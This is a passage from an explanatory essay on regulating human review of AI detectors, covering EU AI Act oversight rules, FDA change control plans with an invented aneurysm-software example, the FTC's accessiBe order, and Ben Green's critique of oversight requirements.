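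The amendments also moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 14 doesn't apply directly, though the European Commission can add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law. This affects one of the clearest examples of a hazard detector in the Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a camera system that stops a factory robot when someone enters its work area. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, and it may then limit Article 14 for those products too.

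Systems already on the market when the rule takes effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment doesn't define a significant change, so it isn't clear whether retraining on reviewers' corrections would count. If it did, a maker might avoid retraining an old detector to keep its exemption, even after reviewers had found mistakes.

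Under Article 43 of the original 2024 Act, makers of newer systems that keep learning don't need a fresh assessment for changes they specified at the first one. Article 15 requires makers to limit the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, as happens when a detector learns from its own uncorrected mistakes.

### Planning a medical detector's updates in advance

The FDA has gone much further in developing the idea of specifying changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can release the planned updates without applying again for each one.

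The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the FDA guidance isn't legally binding. But StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that changes outside the authorised plan still need FDA review. The guidance also covers labelling and quality-control duties, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

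Suppose a company sells software that finds 90% of the aneurysms on brain scans. Radiologists keep deleting its flags on harmless variations in artery shape, and the company wants to retrain the software on those deletions. The company and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Intended change | Retrain the model up to twice a year to reduce false flags on harmless artery shapes. Keep the same purpose, patients and type of scan. |
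| Training data | Use a deletion only if a second radiologist, who hasn't seen the first one's decision, agrees that there is no aneurysm. |
| Test | Use 900 scans with an aneurysm and 900 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Specialists label them without seeing the software's flags. |
| Limits | Release the update only if false flags fall by at least 10% and the 95% confidence interval for recall lies entirely above 86%. |
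| Release | Tell hospitals what changed, and keep the old version ready to restore. |
| Likely effects | The model may learn to ignore small aneurysms that resemble harmless shapes, so report recall for those separately. |

The size of the test set matters as much as the limit. With 900 aneurysms, an update that still found 90% would pass the recall test about 97% of the time, and one that found only 86% would pass about 3% of the time. With 100, the company would have to reject about two out of three updates that were as good as the original.

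The fixed limit also prevents a slow decline in recall. If the plan instead let each version lose one percentage point compared with the last, ten updates over five years could reduce recall from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Colacci and colleagues found a similar danger in their hospital model.

These tests measure the software alone. Radiologists might search less carefully once its flags became more reliable, as people did in the experiment by Moher and colleagues. The company could therefore add a test in which radiologists read the same scans with the old and new versions. If the company wanted the software to read a different type of scan, it would need to go back to the FDA, because this plan doesn't cover that change.

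### The accessiBe order

In April 2025 the FTC issued a final order against accessiBe, one of the companies whose critics Su and colleagues had mentioned in 2022.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe advertised that one line of code would immediately make a website meet 30% of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard. The company said its AI would bring the site into line with the other 70% within 48 hours, then rescan it every 24 hours to keep it compliant. The standard plan cost $490 a year.

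The FTC alleged that accessiBe's tool in some cases failed to fix basic features such as menus, headings, tables and images. Silktide, a web software company, quotes the FTC as alleging that accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly all the sites they tested. The agency also accused accessiBe of paying for reviews that looked independent. AccessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

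Full compliance requires every part of a site to meet every relevant criterion. Suppose a site has 200 features and a tool handles each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole site complies is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). A tool could therefore fix many problems and still leave most of its customers with sites that don't comply.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. It also bars the company from claiming, without reliable evidence, that its automated products can make any website compliant or keep it compliant. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods accepted in their profession. Claims about the products' performance must meet the same standard. Before customers pay, accessiBe must tell them that the product won't fix connected pages on other companies' domains unless those domains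 also use it. For five years, the company must keep any tests and complaints that contradict its claims. The order lasts at least 20 years.

The order binds only accessiBe and doesn't require human review, but the law behind it applies much more widely. When the FTC announced the case, its consumer protection director, Samuel Levine, said that overstating a product's AI capabilities "without adequate evidence is deceptive". A company whose app found 83% of hazards in ten test homes could safely advertise that result, but a promise to make any home safe would be hard to support.

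False claims can also discourage people from checking. In its replies to public comments, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc* (2025), the FTC acknowledged a commenter's concern that website owners who use an ineffective tool in good faith may delay adopting a better one. Similarly, someone who believes an app has found every hazard in the house has little reason to look for more.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

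Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that they can make matters worse. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. The requirement then creates a false sense of security, and an agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will check it. When something goes wrong, both the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

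Green proposes that institutions should have to justify a system before using it. An agency would first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval.

For a school gun detector, the district might have to report how often the software flags harmless objects, how many of those flags reviewers reject, and how long a cancellation takes to reach everyone who received the alert. Measuring that delay would require a drill, which might have exposed the problem at Kenwood before a real alert did. The FDA's process resembles the first half of Green's proposal because a maker must submit evidence before selling a device, but it doesn't put the decision to a democratic vote.

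One reply to Green is that reviewers add knowledge that no advance test can supply, such as what a caller said or what is in a bottle. The record of Allegheny County's call workers also suggests that oversight can catch many mistakes under good conditions, which weakens Green's premise.

Review also gives people a way to contest a result. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations look to EU data protection law for guidance. That law gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome in some fully automated decisions. A reviewer who catches few mistakes unprompted might still correct one when the person affected explains it.

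These replies are good reasons to keep human review, which Green doesn't propose abolishing, but they don't justify using it to excuse an inaccurate detector. An appeal also comes too late for some harms. Taki Allen couldn't contest the alert before police handcuffed him, and a resident who doesn't know about a hazard can't contest a missing warning.

The stronger objection to Green's proposal is its cost. A small charity wanting to use a home-scanning app might not be able to afford a trial of its reviewers, and the homes might then not be inspected at all. It would make sense to demand more evidence for a system that can send armed police than for one that suggests moving a rug.

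### Who is responsible for a mistake that a reviewer approved?

None of the three rules fully settles this. Article 14 divides oversight measures between the maker and the organisation that uses the system, and Article 26 requires that organisation to give overseers training, authority and support. Other law, such as the law on negligence and defective products, determines who must compensate an injured person.

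It seems fair to hold reviewers responsible only for mistakes they had the information, time and authority to prevent, even though they are the easiest people to blame because they made the last recorded decision. A resident who reads "soy sauce" on a bottle and still reports it as medicine is responsible for that mistake. A radiologist who must clear a scan every 25 seconds shares responsibility with the hospital that set the pace. If a company tells reviewers to forward any doubtful alert, the company should be responsible for the resulting false alarms.

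The maker is most responsible when it knew about a weakness and didn't disclose it. A reviewer who trusts a 90% confidence score can't know that alerts with such scores are usually wrong if the maker hasn't said so. The maker is also responsible for how it uses the reviewer's confirmation. If it trains the next model on a mistaken confirmation without a second check, the reviewer can't prevent the resulting errors.

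Approval should also cover only what the reviewer checked. An occupational therapist who confirms 12 warnings from a resident's photographs hasn't certified that the home has no other hazards. The label "A therapist checked these 12 warnings but did not search for other hazards" would be more accurate than "Reviewed by a therapist", and the resident would know that someone still needs to look for them.

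To settle a dispute, an organisation would need to know which version of the detector raised the flag, what the reviewer saw, how long they had and what they decided. Without this information, an investigator may find only the reviewer's name and a note that they approved the result. Developers need much of the same information to retrain the detector.
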